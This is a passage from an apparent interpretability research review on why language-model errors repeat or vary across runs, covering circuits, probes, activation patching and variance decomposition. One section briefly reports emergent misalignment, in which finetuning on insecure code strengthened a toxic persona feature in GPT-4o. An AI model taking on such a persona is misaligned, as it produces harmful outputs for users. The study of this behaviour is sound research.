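This suggests a hypothesis about *pathways*, the computations that raise an answer's score. An error would repeat if the pathway to one wrong answer were much stronger than all others, and errors would vary if two pathways were about equally strong or if none were strong. No published experiment seems to have tested this by changing a pathway's strength and then sampling many runs, but several studies are relevant to parts of it.

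The table shows how this would work for a one-token answer at temperature 1. Pathways raise the scores of two wrong answers, A and B, while twenty other answers each have a score of 0.

| Situation | Score of A | Score of B | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of any other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pathway dominates | 8 | 2 | 0.991 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| Two strong pathways are tied | 8 | 8 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.003 |
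| Neither pathway is strong | 1 | 1 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.786 |

A tie between strong pathways produces two answers across repeated runs, while weak pathways produce many. Orgad and colleagues found both patterns, and their probes detected the many-answer pattern much better than the two-answer one. This is consistent with two different internal states, but it isn't evidence about pathways.

Part of the hypothesis is true by definition. The gap between the scores fixes the probabilities of one-token answers, so a repeated error always has a large gap. The hypothesis explains something only if the gap comes from separate computations that a researcher can change one at a time, which may not be the case. A single computation could give two answers equal scores, for instance by retrieving two people with similar names. Several weak pathways could all raise the score of the same wrong answer, which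 would then repeat even though no single pathway dominates. In a long response, the near-tie might occur at a forking token, long before the answer.

### Recall against copying

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used 10,000 prompts to make two pathways compete, one that recalls a fact and one that copies from the prompt. For example, after "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", recall leads to "Apple" and copying leads to "Google". The prompts used only facts that the model completed correctly without the redefinition. Most of the work was on GPT-2 Small, with additional tests on Pythia 6.9B.

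To trace the competition, they multiplied each component's output by the unembedding matrix, which shows how much the component adds to each token's score. In early layers, "Apple" was most readable at the word "iPhone", and "Google" at its own position. Attention then moved both kinds of information to the last position. Both scores rose from layer to layer, and the copied word began to pull ahead after the fifth of the twelve layers. The copied word ended up more probable than the factual one in 96% of the prompts.

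The two pathways were less separate than hypothesised. The most active attention heads all attended to the copied word, whichever answer they made more likely. Those that made the factual answer more likely did so mainly by lowering the score of "Google" rather than raising the score of "Apple".

Ortu and colleagues also substantially strengthened the factual answer by multiplying a few attention values by a constant. To study variation, a researcher could increase the constant in small steps past the point where the two words are tied, sampling many runs at each step. If the hypothesis is right, the answers should shift from nearly always "Google" to a mixture, and then to nearly always "Apple".

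However, the published comparison uses the scores from one pass per prompt, not repeated runs. The 96% is a share of prompts, so a prompt where "Google" scores slightly higher than "Apple" counts the same as one where it scores far higher. The gap in scores for each prompt would be more informative. If only these two words are likely, a gap of 0.5 means "Google" comes up in 62% of runs, and a gap of 5 means it comes up in 99.3%.

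It's also debatable whether "Google" is an error here, since the model was asked for a redefinition. The experiment explains how text in the prompt can override a stored fact, but most exam questions contain no such text.

The heads may also be harder to separate in newer models. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main results on GPT-2 and Pythia, but found much less specialisation among the heads of Llama 3.1 8B. If few heads belong clearly to one pathway, switching off a few of them won't weaken that pathway while leaving the other intact.

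### Arithmetic from many partial rules

The evidence suggests that arithmetic answers come from many small contributions rather than two competing computations. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts with single-token answers, such as "226 − 68 =", in four models, including Llama 3 8B.

They searched for the circuit by replacing the output of one attention head or feed-forward layer at a time with its output from another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". They measured how much the probability of the right answer fell and how much the probability of the other prompt's answer rose. A few attention heads carried the numbers and the operator to the last position, where feed-forward layers in the second half of the network raised the answer's score.

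To test the circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average activations. *Faithfulness* is the share of the full model's performance that then remains:

faithfulness = (circuit only − everything replaced) / (full model − everything replaced)

The circuit scored 0.96 on average. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5% of them) were enough to keep faithfulness high.

Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the most important neurons by the type of rule they follow. They then switched off the neurons of one type at a time, and compared accuracy on prompts where that rule applies with accuracy on other prompts. They concluded that these rules, which they call a "bag of heuristics", together produce most of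 the correct answers.

A made-up example shows how the same mechanism could produce both kinds of error. Suppose three rules apply to 226 − 68. One supports results from 150 to 180, another supports those from 140 to 165, and the third supports those that end in 8. Only 158, the right answer, gets support from all three. If the last-digit rule fails to activate, the sixteen numbers from 150 to 165 are tied, and the model gives a different one in almost every run. If the rule instead wrongly supports results that end in 6, then 156 has the most support, and the model gives it every time if its lead is large enough.

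On this account, errors vary when a rule is missing and repeat when a rule is wrong. The published circuit can't confirm this, because Nikankin and colleagues searched for it using only prompts that the models completed correctly, and measured probabilities and accuracy without sampling repeated answers. A direct test would sort wrong answers by whether they repeat over many runs, then compare which rules were active in each group.

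### Does one task use one mechanism?

The hypothesis also assumes that a model has several ways of doing the same task. Two groups published apparently conflicting results about this in 2026.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, argue that the usual search for circuits hides such diversity by averaging over all the examples in a dataset. To show this, they mixed two unrelated tasks, addition and *entity binding*, in which a prompt states what several boxes contain and then asks about one of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, meaning that it did worse than replacing everything. The entity-binding circuit scored only 0.12 on addition. Yet the single circuit found from the mixed data scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, as well as or better than each task's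 own circuit. Almost all its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism.

They then created variants of each of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, the complexity or the kind of words used. For 136 pairs of variants, they tested whether the circuit from one variant also worked on the other:

- In 43 pairs, both circuits worked on both variants.
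- In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant.
- In 7 pairs, neither did.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth item.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) study a simpler task and reach a different conclusion. The prompt contains a sequence of tokens such as A B C D and later repeats A B C, and the model has to continue with D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and contained different connections. But the connections found only for one frequency range also helped with tokens from the other ranges. In all but the smallest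 model, a core shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

They call this *phantom specialisation*, because the circuits look specialised but seem to do the same computation. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one that copies from the prompt and one that uses memorised pairs. Switching off components confirmed that the rules relied on different parts of the network, and the tests detected the difference. The tests could still have missed very small differences, or differences between features inside a component.

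The two sets of results are compatible. Rai and colleagues included a copying task much like this one, and all nine of its pairs transferred in both directions. The clearest failures came from tasks with more complicated sentences. Rai and colleagues also based their case mainly on whether circuits work on other variants, the kind of test that Makou and colleagues recommend, rather than on whether the circuits look different.

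Still, only 7 of the 136 pairs are strong evidence for separate mechanisms. When a circuit transfers in only one direction, one mechanism may include the other. Rai and colleagues also estimated noise by resampling the test prompts, which doesn't capture how much a circuit changes between extractions. They describe the groups their method finds as hypotheses about mechanisms, which seems right.

Even if a model does use different mechanisms within a task, that does not by itself explain why its errors vary between runs. These comparisons are all between different prompts, whereas repeated runs on one prompt use the same mechanism at least until a sampled token differs. Different mechanisms could explain why a model repeats its error on one question and makes varying errors on another. They could explain differences between runs of one question only if an early token, such as one that selects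 a method, leads to text that activates a different mechanism.

### An unstable method can look like an unstable model

Suppose a model answers a question thirty times, with fifteen runs ending in A and fifteen in B. A researcher extracts one circuit from each group and finds that they share only half of their connections. This difference alone wouldn't show that the model switches between two pathways, because circuits extracted from two random groups of A runs might also share only half of their connections.

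Makou and colleagues found this kind of instability when they repeated an extraction within one frequency range, with the model's weights and the task unchanged. They attribute it to redundancy. If two connections do the same job, an algorithm can remove either one without harming performance, and tiny differences between the examples determine which one it keeps.

The choice of circuit-finding method matters at least as much. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares two common methods on the same tasks and models. It measures overlap as the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits found by different methods for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while circuits found by the same method for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Comparing circuits across methods would therefore show larger differences than the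 tasks themselves produce.

One remedy is to keep only what survives repetition. The method in *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) runs any circuit-finding algorithm many times on random subsets of the examples. It includes a component if it appears in more than a share τ of the circuits, excludes it if it is missing from more than that share, and otherwise leaves the question open. If each example has a probability d of being left out of a subset, then with high confidence the included and excluded components stay the same after any r changes to the example set, where

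r = log(1.5 − τ) / log d, rounded down

With τ = 0.95 and d = 0.9, the result holds for up to 5 added, removed or replaced examples. In tests on GPT-2 Small, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than the ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. Certification makes the circuit a more stable description, but it can still be wrong, because an algorithm can make the same mistake on every subset.

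For the thirty runs in the example, the researcher would need to compare the overlap between the A and B circuits with the overlap between circuits from random halves of the A runs. The researcher would then test whether the A circuit also reproduces answer B when it processes the text of a B run. If it does, the two groups probably share a mechanism and differ only in their text.

A stable circuit may also be too coarse or too fine to manipulate. Li and Subramani tested six tasks on five models. Circuits made of attention heads and feed-forward layers were consistent across examples. With one of the two methods, components that appeared in at least half of the examples made up a median of 89% of each example's circuit. But removing another task's circuit lowered accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own; the average difference was 0.7 percentage points. Circuits made of neurons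 were specific to their task but hardly recurred across examples, and the corresponding median was 3.9%.

This makes the hypothesis hard to test in practice. Switching off whole components to weaken one pathway will probably damage the competing pathway too, and switching off individual neurons may require finding new ones for every question.

### Predicting a disagreement and causing one

Some models can take the same question as audio or as an image, and may answer differently depending on the format. *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (Cho and Park, 2026) compares audio and image versions of multiple-choice questions in three such models, including Qwen2.5-Omni and a version of Gemma 4. The wording and order of the four options were the same in both versions.

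They trained a probe on the activation at the position where the model gives its answer, to predict which option the model would choose. The probe's weights span three directions, which they call the *answer subspace*. They then removed those directions from the activations and trained a second probe to predict whether the audio and image answers would differ. This second probe did better on what remained than on the answer subspace, and two directions held most of the information.

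With the largest shifts, moving the activations within the answer subspace changed 83% to 100% of the answers, while moving them along the directions that predict disagreement changed hardly any, about as few as moving them along random directions.

They could also make a model's answers disagree. They took 60 questions that a model answered the same way from audio and image, and shifted the answer subspace for only one of the two versions. The answers then differed for 77% to 100% of the questions, depending on the model and task. When they applied the same shift to both versions, only 5% to 25% differed.

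The comparison between the two sets of directions isn't quite even, because Cho and Park scaled each shift to how much activations normally vary along the directions in question. In one model and task, normal variation was almost nine times as large in the answer subspace, so the shifts there were almost nine times as long. Scaling this way is sensible for testing what natural variation does, but it leaves open whether shifts of equal length along the other directions would have had an effect.

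It is also unsurprising that changing the part of an activation that encodes the answer changes the answer. The experiment shows where a disagreement becomes visible but does not explain why the audio and image led to different answers. As the researchers acknowledge, the directions that predict disagreement might reflect a question's difficulty or ambiguity.

Each version of a question went through the model once, without sampling, so the study doesn't cover variation between repeated runs. Its setup is closer to changing the examples in a prompt than to sampling different tokens. The study does suggest that steering along an uncertainty probe's direction may have no effect on variance, even if variance has an internal cause.

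### Right answers from wrong reasoning

If an error comes from competition between computations, runs that end in a wrong answer should still contain some trace of the computation that leads to the right one. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas looked for such traces in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on school math problems from GSM8K (*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, 2026).

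The model first solved each problem step by step. It then got the same problem with an instruction to give only the answer, which lowered Llama's accuracy from 84.6% to 8.7%. In this second run, the researchers replaced the activation at the last token of the prompt with one from the written reasoning and let the model continue. They repeated this for every token of the reasoning and about half of the layers.

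At least one of these patches made Llama give the right answer on 99.5% of the problems, including all but six of the roughly 200 it had got wrong with step-by-step reasoning.

The figure counts the best of many attempts, so luck alone could make it high. Llama's reasoning on these problems is about 170 tokens long, which gives around 2,700 patches per problem. If each patch had an independent 0.2% chance of producing the right number by luck, more than 99% of problems would have at least one success. But luck doesn't seem to explain everything, because when the researchers replaced the activations behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, only 20.7% still led to the right answer. Successful patches were also more common in correct reasoning than in wrong reasoning.

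But an activation can help without containing the solution. Patches from early in the reasoning worked best, and often made the model write out its steps despite the instruction. When it wrote them out in full, it was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% when it gave only an answer. Some patches may therefore help mainly by making the model reason again, which gives it a second attempt. On problems the model solves in only some runs, a second attempt would often succeed anyway. To separate these explanations, one could compare the patches with an equal number of ordinary sampled runs.

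A follow-up study, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026), extended the experiment to 25 tasks. It labeled an activation *recovering* if patching it led to the right answer and *failed* otherwise. Linear probes distinguished the two with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen.

For each question, the researchers then averaged the recovering activations (c⁺) and the failed ones (c⁻) from its own reasoning and combined them into a direction:

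d = c⁺ − 0.5 c⁻

They turned the activation at the last token of the direct-answer prompt to point along d, without changing its length.

| Average accuracy over 25 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Direct answer, turned towards d | 85% | 86% |
| Direct answer, turned towards c⁻ | 9% | 16% |
| Direct answer, turned towards the task's average d | 46% | 50% |

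With the question's own direction, the models used about 19 tokens per response instead of around 200. They correctly answered 64% (Llama) and 70% (Qwen) of the questions they had got wrong both when answering directly and when reasoning.

However, the method needs the answer key, because the labels depend on which patches gave the right answer. On a true-or-false question, averaging the activations that lead to "True" and subtracting some of those that lead to "False" will produce a direction towards "True". The average direction for a task didn't help, and neither did a model trained to predict the direction from the prompt. Mehrafarin and Konstas have therefore shown that a direction to the right answer usually exists, but not that the network can find it. A useful comparison would be to build a direction to one chosen wrong answer for each question in the same way. If that worked just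 as well, the right answer would have no special status in the activations.

Both studies used greedy decoding, so they don't show whether the wrong answers would have varied. If the dominance hypothesis is right, recovering activations should be rare in reasoning that leads to a self-consistent error, because the wrong pathway dominates, and more common in reasoning that leads to an inconsistent one. The same method could test this prediction. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) draws distinctions that would suit such a test, separating problems that a model fails on every attempt, problems it solves on another attempt, and responses that could still succeed until one particular step.

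### Could contradictory models be switching personas?

One of the finetuned models that Graham and colleagues tested gave contradictory answers about who it was. Such contradictions may arise because finetuning strengthens several *personas*, or characters that a model has learned to imitate, and each run ends up with one of them. Under the hypothesis, these personas would be nearly tied pathways that affect many answers at once.

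There is evidence that personas have a counterpart in activations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to compare GPT-4o before and after finetuning on bad data such as insecure code. They found several persona features, and one associated with toxic characters had the strongest control over the bad behaviour. Strengthening this feature in the original model produced the behaviour, and suppressing it in the finetuned models made the behaviour less common. But a feature could raise the rate of bad answers without switching on and off between runs, if it had the same moderate strength in every run and made each answer a little more likely to be bad.

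Repeated runs on one prompt can't begin with different personas, so the switch would have to follow from a sampled token. A response that opens with "I'm an AI" and one that opens with "I'm a" would then continue as different characters. Testing this requires activations from many runs of the same finetuned model, so it has to be a model with open weights or one whose developer does the experiment. Several results would support the explanation:

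- Soon after the runs diverge, the strength of a persona feature falls into separate clusters instead of varying smoothly around one value.
- The cluster predicts which position the run will take, before the text has stated it.
- Holding the feature at one value in every run makes the answers agree more, while holding a random feature of similar strength doesn't.
- The original model, tested on the same questions, shows no such clusters.

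One can also calculate how much of the variation personas account for. The entropy of the positions splits exactly into two parts:

entropy of positions = information from the persona + entropy within each persona

Suppose half of the runs have one persona and half have another, and the model takes each of two positions half the time. The total entropy is then 0.69 nats. If the persona fully determines the position, it accounts for all 0.69 nats. If the model takes both positions equally often under each persona, the persona accounts for none of the entropy, even if the feature clearly switches between runs.

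A feature measured after the model has written "I'm a human" will match that position simply because it reflects the text. Swapping the feature's value between two runs just before the model states its position in each would be a stronger test. If the positions swap too, the feature probably helps cause them. If they don't, the persona may be a by-product of the words already written, or the contradictions may have another cause, such as the loss of ability that Graham and colleagues measured in their two most incoherent models.

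## What would link an internal cause to the bias and variance of errors?

Calculating bias and variance requires many runs on the same question, as well as the right answer. An activation comes from one token of one run. The network may favour some answer, but its activations contain no label showing whether that answer is right. An explanation therefore has to connect activations measured in single runs to statistics calculated across many runs.

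Runs with a fixed prompt have the same activations before the first sampled token, apart from numerical noise, so a probe on those activations gives the same output for every run. That output may be a good estimate of how often the model will succeed or how much its answers will vary. But if we use it to rank the runs on one question, its AUROC is exactly 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

Once the runs have sampled different tokens, their activations differ too. But as *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* points out, the text so far fully determines the activations, so they can't contain any information about the outcome that the text doesn't already imply. They are still worth studying because they show which information the network has computed, and because researchers can change them.

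### Splitting the variance by activation

The *law of total variance* connects the two levels. For one question, let Y be 1 if a run ends in the right answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let h be the activation at token t. Then

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | h]) + E[Var(Y | h)]

E[Y | h] is the chance of success for runs with activation h at token t. Its variance measures how much that chance differs between runs. E[Var(Y | h)] is the average variance that remains among runs with the same activation, because their outcomes still depend on later tokens.

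Suppose a model succeeds in 50% of its runs, and its activations divide the runs into two equal groups with success rates of 90% and 10%. The total variance in success is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's rate differs from the overall rate by 0.4, so the variance between groups is 0.4² = 0.16. The variance within each group is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The division therefore accounts for 0.16 / 0.25 = 64% of the total variance.

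If a model never gets a question right, Y is always 0 and has no variance, even if its wrong answers differ between runs. To include such questions, one can do the calculation separately for each possible answer, setting Y = 1 when a run gives that answer, and add up the results. The total is the Brier variance.

Bias depends on the average answer over all runs, which stays the same however we divide them, so it doesn't appear in this formula. An activation that is identical in every run accounts for 0% of the variance, but it could be the whole reason the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. We can only find causes of bias by changing something in all runs or by comparing questions.

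### Tracing the share along a run

Before the first sampled token, the share is 0%. Once the model has written its answer, it is 100%. To find out where it rises, a researcher can take these steps:

1. Sample a number of runs on one question and cut them all off after the same number of tokens.
2. Let the model continue many times from each cut. The share of right answers estimates the chance of success at that point, which I'll call V.
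3. Divide the variance of V between the runs by the total variance of Y.
4. Repeat this for later cuts.

This gives the share for the entire text so far, which never falls as the text gets longer. The share for a single activation can be smaller, and it can fall. The activation at a comma may hold little information about V, even though the model can still use attention at later tokens to retrieve what earlier activations contain. Researchers can estimate an activation's share by training a probe to predict V from it and measuring how much of the variance in V the predictions account for in new runs.

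The total variance is the sum, over all tokens, of the average squared change in V. A forking token that moves the chance of success from 50% to either 90% or 10% contributes 0.16, and so do sixteen tokens together that each move it by 10 percentage points. The share jumps in the first case and rises gradually in the second.

*TPPO* (2026), which is about training reasoning models, uses Bayes' rule to calculate the effect of a single token. When the model draws a token, the log-odds of success change by

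ln( P(token | the run will succeed) / P(token | the run will fail) )

where both probabilities are conditional on the text so far. Suppose success is at 50%, and a certain token comes next in 60% of the runs that will succeed and 20% of those that will fail. Drawing it triples the odds, and success rises to 75%. If the token is equally common in both groups, drawing it changes nothing, however uncertain the model was about it.

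The limit on the length of continuations can distort the curve. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), Bulut cut off responses by two small models and allowed 1,024 more reasoning tokens. Success often jumped at some point, usually because the rest of the solution had become short enough to fit rather than because the model had made a breakthrough. Only 1 of 178 combinations of problem and model still counted as a breakthrough when compared with fresh attempts that got the same total number of tokens. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) avoids this problem by subtracting the length of the partial response from a total limit of 32,000 tokens, so a late cut gets no extra room.

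Looking only at failed runs is also misleading. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* proves that, among runs that will end correctly, the chance of success can only rise on average with the next token. By the same argument, it falls on average among runs that will fail. Over all runs, the average doesn't change. We would therefore see a steady decline before a wrong answer whatever the cause, so the decline isn't evidence of a particular mechanism.

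### Why accounting for variance isn't causing it

In the HotpotQA response where the model wrote "Mia Sara", "Robin" was also likely. A few tokens later, a probe that detects which name the text contains would account for nearly all the variance in the final answer. But removing the probe's direction from the activation at that token would probably not change the answer, because the name is already in the text and later tokens can still get it from other activations.

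The activation before the draw accounts for none of the variance, but changing it could make every run write "Robin". An activation can therefore have the largest effect on the variance even when its share of the variance is zero. The share shows when the runs' outcomes separate, and the place to look for a cause is just before that point.

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) tested whether directions that predict correct reasoning can also cause it, using a model with 3 million parameters. They trained it on an arithmetic game in which a player combines six numbers to reach a target and can go back after a dead end. A program can calculate exactly whether the target is still reachable, so this didn't have to be estimated from continuations. Linear probes predicted whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC that rose to about 0.94 by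 the end of the response. The researchers then steered the model with the probes' weights, with differences in means, and with vectors optimised directly to make right answers more likely. None of these directions consistently improved the model's reasoning.

The high score at the end is unsurprising because most of the solution has been written by then. A model this small may also work differently from a large one. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that adding a direction that predicts success will make the model succeed.

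### What an explanation would have to show

Predictions have to work *within* a question, meaning that they distinguish the right runs from the wrong runs on the same question. Bulut shows why the usual AUROC isn't enough. If λ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both runs answer the same question, then

AUROC = λ × AUROC within questions + (1 − λ) × AUROC between questions

Many studies use one run per question, so λ is 0 and the score measures only whether the probe separates easy questions from hard ones.

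This changes how we should read the finding in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* that a probe can predict success after a few reasoning tokens. Bulut closely reconstructed the experiment using public data with 256 responses per mathematics problem from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. At the fourth token, the probe had an AUROC of 0.849 across problems, but only 0.496 within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong responses. That is no better than guessing, and the same was true at all the later points up to token 512. A probe trained specifically on differences within problems did slightly better, with 0.556 at token 32.

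I would expect near-chance results at the fourth token, because the runs have hardly had time to diverge. The results for later tokens are more informative, though a linear probe on the last layer could miss something. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports some contrary evidence from a model that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly. Across questions, features of the question predicted success about as well as activations did, but when two answers to the same question were compared, the activations still carried a signal of success.

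Any comparison across questions needs a control for difficulty. On 192,315 responses from DeepSeek-R1, Bulut predicted whether a response was right using only the results of other attempts at the same problem. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.873, which is within the range published for probes. A probe has to beat a baseline like this before we can conclude that it carries information about the individual run.

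The analysis also needs to control for response length. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) removes the part that response length can predict from both the activations and the difficulty scores before training its probes. When runs of the same question are compared at the same token position, they are all equally long so far, so length so far can't help a probe. Final length is harder to control for, because a wrong turn may make a run longer, and removing the effect of length would then remove part of what we want to explain. It seems best to report results with and without the correction for final length.

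*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* used repeated continuations to find the step at which wrong responses by Qwen3 models became unrecoverable, meaning that hardly any continuation still succeeded. This typically happened about 70% to 75% of the way through the response. A simple baseline that always guesses a fixed fraction of the response's length was at least as accurate as any single probe tested.

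The same study shows that a probe's output depends heavily on its training. It compared wrong responses that became unrecoverable partway with wrong responses that could still have succeeded at every point it checked. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on final results rated the unrecoverable response as more likely to be right in 76% of pairs. Another probe, which read the same activations but was trained partly on the success rates of continuations, did so in only 40%. The two probes also differed in other ways, so their training labels may not fully explain the gap. Either way, a researcher who is free to choose the training method after seeing the results can find support for opposite conclusions.

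A successful explanation also needs an intervention, and both bias and variance must be measured on runs that weren't used to choose it. Variance alone isn't enough because it can fall whether the model becomes more accurate or less. Suppose a model is right in half of its runs and gives the same wrong answer in the rest, so that its Brier bias² and variance are both 0.5. One intervention raises the success rate to 80% and another lowers it to 20%. Both reduce the variance to 0.32, but bias² falls to 0.08 with the first and rises to 1.28 with the second.

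The comparison should include random directions of the same length, and also the same intervention at a place where it shouldn't work. Cho and Park did this in their study of audio and image questions. Shifting the directions that encode the answer changed 89 to 100 of 100 answers at about three quarters of the network's depth, but at most 3 in an earlier layer, before the answer was readable. This makes it less likely that the shift merely damaged the activations.

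The same method should account for self-consistent errors. These have zero variance, so there is no variance to attribute to different activations. An explanation would need to cover something else, such as how strong an intervention must be before the answer starts to vary. Self-consistent errors may be common. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, more than half of the wrong responses were to problems on which the model had almost no chance of success from the start. However, the study recorded only whether continuations were right, so the model may still give different wrong answers to some of these problems.

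Finally, the explanation has to work on tasks that weren't used to develop it. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that predicting and intervening are necessary but not sufficient signs of understanding, because one can predict a property by fitting a curve without knowing what drives it. They also note that most circuit studies examine a single model, so we usually don't know whether the circuit exists in a larger version or in a copy trained from another seed. In their view, a real explanation would also say why training produced the behaviour. I think that is more than we need here, because we could understand why a finished model's answers vary without knowing how training produced that variation, though we would then have to check each new model separately.

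### How too few runs distort the results

The usual way to estimate bias and variance is to treat the average of the observed runs as the model's true average answer. But the observed average is pulled towards the runs that it is made of, so the runs look closer together than they are. With R independent runs, the estimates are on average

estimated variance = (1 − 1/R) × true variance

estimated bias² = true bias² + (1/R) × true variance

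The total error is unaffected, but 1/R of the variance moves into bias. Over many questions, measured error incoherence is therefore about (1 − 1/R) times its true value:

| Runs per question | Measured incoherence if the true value is 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.54 |
| 30 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.59 |

One can correct this by multiplying the estimated variance by R / (R − 1) and subtracting the increase from bias². This correction works for the Brier score and unit tests, but not for the KL version.

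With thirty runs, the distortion is too small to affect the main findings of Hägele and colleagues. It could be larger on GPQA and MMLU, where their thirty runs used only ten sets of example questions. If all the variance came from the examples, the thirty runs would be equivalent to ten independent ones, and a tenth of the variance would be counted as bias. The distortion is most dangerous when an experiment's conditions have different numbers of runs. With 100 runs before an intervention and 10 after it, incoherence would seem to fall from 0.59 to 0.54 even if the intervention did nothing.

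Estimating V has a similar problem. Suppose the chance of success is 50% at every cut, so the true share is 0%. With four continuations per cut, the estimated rates will still differ by chance, with a variance of 0.25 / 4 = 0.0625. Dividing by the total variance of 0.25 gives an apparent share of 25%. Subtracting the average of v(1 − v) / (m − 1) from the variance between cuts corrects this, where v is the estimated success rate at a cut and m is the number of continuations per cut.

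The correction applies to averages, but individual values remain noisy. Bulut took 148 points in responses from which one, two or three of four attempts had succeeded, and ran four more attempts from each. After eight attempts, 55 points still had three to five successes, and the others had moved towards reliable success or failure. Noise can also hide a real relation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, a correlation was 0.51 with thirty runs per problem but averaged 0.44 with five.

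### A feasible experiment

No published study seems to meet all of these requirements, but one experiment could cover most of them. It needs an open-weight model that reasons at length, such as Qwen3-8B. It also needs competition problems with whole-number answers, so that no judge has to decide which answers match. The prompt stays fixed and the temperature is 0.6.

To choose problems, the researchers have the model answer 600 problems 30 times each. They select 80 that it gets right in 20% to 80% of runs, and 40 on which at least 29 of the 30 runs give the same wrong answer. If too few problems qualify, they screen more. Some problems will meet these criteria by chance, so they use the screening runs only for selection.

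To trace the variance, they take 40 of the 80 varying problems, cut twenty new runs at eight points each, and continue sixteen times from each cut. They then look for forking tokens between the cuts where the success rate changes most. The largest of many noisy changes is usually an overestimate, so they check each fork with 100 continuations on either side.

*Testing an uncertainty signal.* The continuations also show how undecided the model was at each cut. For every problem and cut, the researchers average the activations of the most undecided runs and subtract the average for the most decided ones. The mean of these differences is the uncertainty direction. Because each difference compares runs on one problem at one point, the direction can't simply encode difficulty or position. The researchers then test four conditions on the other 40 varying problems and the 40 repeated errors, with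 100 fresh runs per problem and condition. At every reasoning token, they add the direction to the activations, subtract it, add a random direction of equal length, or change nothing.

*Testing near-ties.* At 30 confirmed forks, the researchers halve the output of the attention heads and feed-forward layers that most favour the likelier branch, then generate 100 continuations from each fork. As controls, they halve components that favour neither branch, or leave all components unchanged. For repeated errors, they must first find a possible fork. They force the model's second-choice token at 50 uncertain points in a run and generate sixteen continuations from each to see whether the answer changes. They then weaken the leading branch at 20 of these points in the same way.

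Three explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The network uses a general uncertainty signal | Adding the direction raises variance and subtracting it lowers variance. Added strongly enough, it makes repeated errors vary | The direction has no more effect than a random one |
| Two branches are nearly tied at a fork | A few tokens carry most of the variance. Weakening the likelier branch moves final answers to the other one | Weakening it changes the next token but not the mix of final answers |
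| Small differences accumulate | The share rises smoothly and no single token matters much | A few tokens carry more than half of the variance |

Changes in bias provide a further test. If the uncertainty direction flattens the model's probabilities, as entropy neurons do, adding it should raise bias where the model's most common answer is right and lower bias where that answer is wrong. If adding it raises variance but changes bias in some other way, the direction does something besides flattening. Weakening one branch of a near-tie should lower bias if that branch leads to a wrong answer and raise bias if that branch leads to the right one.

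The explanations could each be partly true. A general signal might act mainly at forks, or some problems might have forks while others show gradual accumulation. A negative result for the uncertainty direction would refute only the claim that the network uses this direction, because the same information could exist in a form that adding a vector doesn't change.

With 40 problems and 100 runs per problem, a 10% change in the variance of success between two conditions should be detectable if the effect is similar across problems. The variance will be around 0.2 on these problems, so a 10% change is about 0.02. The sampling error in the variance is at most about 0.025 for each problem, and at most about 0.006 for the difference between conditions averaged over all 40.

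To test the uncertainty direction on a new task, the researchers would apply it unchanged to 40 GPQA questions. If a full run averages 8,000 tokens and a continuation averages 4,000, the whole experiment needs a little over a billion tokens. That is feasible for an academic group; Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report using 25.6 billion in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*.

### Tasks without a single answer

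An agent that works with software over many steps may have several acceptable ways to finish, so there is no single answer to average, but each run can still be scored. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on ordinary office software, includes an expense reimbursement task that several models each attempted three times. One of Alibaba's Qwen models scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another, while ByteDance's Doubao scored 0.10 on all three.

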